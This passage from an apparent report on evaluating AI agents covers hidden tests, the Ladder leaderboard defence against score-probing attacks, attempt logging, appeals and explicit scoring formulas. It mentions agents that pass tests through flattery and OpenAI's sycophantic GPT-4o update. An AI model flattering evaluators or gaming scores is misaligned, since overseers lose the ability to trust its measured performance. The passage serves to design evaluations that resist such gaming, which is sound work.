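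This model's largest limitation for the company is that it treats every gain on a task as real improvement. Hiding the questions may encourage developers to prepare for more kinds of problem, but it doesn't discourage flattery. New questions aren't enough either if the evaluator can't recognise a bad answer, as Eicher's simulation of evolving models suggested. Tune-before-test, which gives every system the same practice before scoring it, involves less secrecy but doesn't discourage flattery either.

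Outsiders can't easily check a hidden test, so they have to trust the evaluator. New content also arrives slowly. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. They argue that publishing every task and rarely updating them, as many benchmarks do, is the worst combination for incentives.

### Giving developers less feedback

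A hidden test can also leak through its scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on a contest with 4,000 secret yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps each set that scores above 50%, and takes the majority answer among those sets for each question. Each set is only slightly better than chance on these questions, but the small advantages add up. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions would produce a final entry that scores about 61% on the test but is still only 50% accurate on new questions.

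Their remedy, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The developer submits a new version, and the operator scores it privately.
2. If the version beats the developer's previous best by more than a set margin, the operator reveals the new score.
3. Otherwise the operator repeats the previous best, whether the version was slightly better or much worse.

With the Ladder, the attacker no longer learns which failed guesses were slightly better than others. In Blum and Hardt's experiments, the usual public score became badly inflated as the attack went on, while the Ladder stayed within the error expected from chance. The usual score's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number.

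The mathematical guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. It limits the error to a constant times the cube root of log(kn)/n, for k submissions and n test questions. Ignoring the constant, the limit with 20 submissions is 42 percentage points for 100 questions and still about 11 for 10,000. The attack experiment is better evidence that the method works, although the version it tested sets its margin with a significance test that Blum and Hardt call mainly heuristic.

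They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, with small changes in the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm there, but it does not show that the Ladder fixes a common problem. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting may be rarer than expected partly because developers who only ask whether a new version clearly beats their best one are already following the Ladder's rule.

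This protection slows feedback to developers. If the company scores B's versions on separate sets of conversations, the difference between two scores has a noise of 4.2 points. If the Ladder used that as its margin, it would not show a repair worth 2 points unless luck pushed the measured gain past the margin. Scoring all versions on the same conversations would allow a smaller margin, because some of the noise would cancel.

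A developer could also open several accounts and combine what it learns from each. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The company should therefore give each team a single account, however many agents or variants it submits.

### Keeping a record of every attempt

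The statistical corrections for luck require the number of variants developers tried. The decomposition requires the scores of retired agents, and regression discontinuity requires first scores rather than final ones. A company that keeps only its current agents' latest results can't use any of these methods later.

Saparning proposes records that nobody can change undetected. Each piece of evidence has a timestamp and a digital fingerprint, and people can add new evidence but not replace the old. Cisco's simpler working system saves meeting transcripts, reference notes, summaries and judges' results as files, so staff can inspect an old comparison after the software that produced it has changed.

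Storing records is easy compared with consistently recording failures. Developers can still run tests on their own machines and submit only the winner, so the log is complete only if the official test is their only source of scores. Records may also contain private data. Cisco published the full files for 92 of its 114 test meetings but withheld the other 22 as confidential, so outsiders can't check all of the work.

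### Letting people overrule the score

IMPACT allowed appeals. In the first year, 85 of the 436 teachers who initially scored in the lower warning band had their ratings changed. In the second year, only 3 of 303 did. The threat of dismissal had a measurable effect only after the second year's scores.

Frequent successful appeals may have made the threat less believable in the first year. But the first dismissals for two consecutive low ratings came just after the second year's scores, so the two explanations can't be separated. The figures also don't show how many of the 85 changes corrected a real mistake.

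Appeals are a limited defence against gaming because developers appeal only when their agent fails. Reviewers will then find agents that failed through bad luck but miss those that passed through good luck or flattery, and each correction will raise the average score of the agents kept. To avoid this, the company could have reviewers also examine a random sample of passing agents without seeing their scores. It should give those reviewers the power to stop an agent, and record their reasons so that it can later compare their decisions with what happened.

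Reviewers can also notice faults that no metric covers, as OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. If reviewers can only block agents, they can't save a favourite that scored badly. The drawback is that an agent that failed through bad luck has to wait for another test.

### The case for an explicit formula

Human reviewers are useful, but if they decided each case without the composite, nobody could see how they weighed one measure against another. They might give cost a large weight when retiring D and ignore it for an agent whose developers they like. With a published formula, D's developers can see that its task success of 45 lowered its score the most, and can argue that a weight of 0.5 is too high.

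Separate targets can hide trade-offs as well. Ho and colleagues cite the US Social Security Administration, which aimed to cut the processing time for disability claims to 215 days, partly through automation. The agency set a separate goal for payment accuracy but said almost nothing about how it would measure the accuracy of the automated tools. If it had combined speed and accuracy in one score, it would have had to state how much error it would accept for a faster decision, or at least readers could have seen that the accuracy of the tools was missing.

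An explicit rule can still reflect its author's bias. Ho and colleagues report that when the United States tied federal agencies' budgets to performance measures, agencies learned to choose targets they could reliably meet. A company's developers could similarly lobby for weights that suit their agents. Stated weights can mislead readers too, because a metric's influence also depends on how much the agents differ on it. The company should publish each metric's spread along with its weight so that others can challenge the formula.

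Evidence from schools gives some support to structured scoring. Dee and Wyckoff report that principals in American schools used to make brief, loosely structured judgements and rate nearly all teachers satisfactory. Under IMPACT, 15% of teachers received one of the two lowest ratings in 2011–12 and 16% received the highest. This wider spread doesn't prove that the ratings were accurate.

Dee and Wyckoff also describe a study from Cincinnati in which rigorous evaluation improved teaching even though its consequences were largely informal. Pupils of evaluated teachers gained 10% of a standard deviation more than other pupils. By contrast, in a Nashville trial, offering mathematics teachers up to $15,000 for better test results had no detectable effect. IMPACT's broader score may have worked better than test results alone, but IMPACT also included coaching and the threat of dismissal, and it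 lasted longer, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

IMPACT relied on both a formula and human judgement, so none of these studies compares the two directly. For most teachers, 75% of the score came from classroom observations, typically five a year, which principals and visiting experts marked against a common rubric. The formula combined these marks with the other measures in the same way for every teacher in the group. A company could do the same with its agents by having trained reviewers mark a sample of conversations without knowing which agent wrote them.
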